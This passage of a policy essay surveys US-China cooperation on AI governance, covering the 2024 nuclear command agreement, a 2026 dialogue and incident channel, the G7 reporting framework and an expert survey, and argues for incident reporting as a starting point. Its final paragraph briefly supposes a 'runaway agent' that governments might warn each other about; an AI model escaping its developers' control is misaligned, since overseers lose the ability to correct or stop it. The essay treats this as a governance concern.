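The United States and China have only begun to cooperate on AI governance. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on it with official talks about other military uses. It also describes disagreements over the role of the United Nations and the values that rules should reflect.

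In September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this, so it is unclear what either side thinks it promised.

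Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which Burnham wants to negotiate through the G20, would bring in more countries and cover disclosure of risks and incidents, but the recent precedent is discouraging. The G7 has a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it updated in May 2026. Weeks later, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the framework, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

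Foreign policy experts expect little from such efforts. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations collected between April and June 2026. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. The most common answer to what might lead to a binding agreement was a US-China deal, and over 70 per cent thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 per cent were North American. The responses were collected before the September dialogue began.

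Incident reporting is probably the most promising starting point for these talks. Uuk's respondents rated it highest, the study of nine policy areas found strong benefits from sharing it, and Egan and colleagues recommend working even with adversaries on incident response. A government can warn another about a runaway agent without revealing its chips or opening a data centre to inspectors. The warning would still depend on the company telling its own government first.
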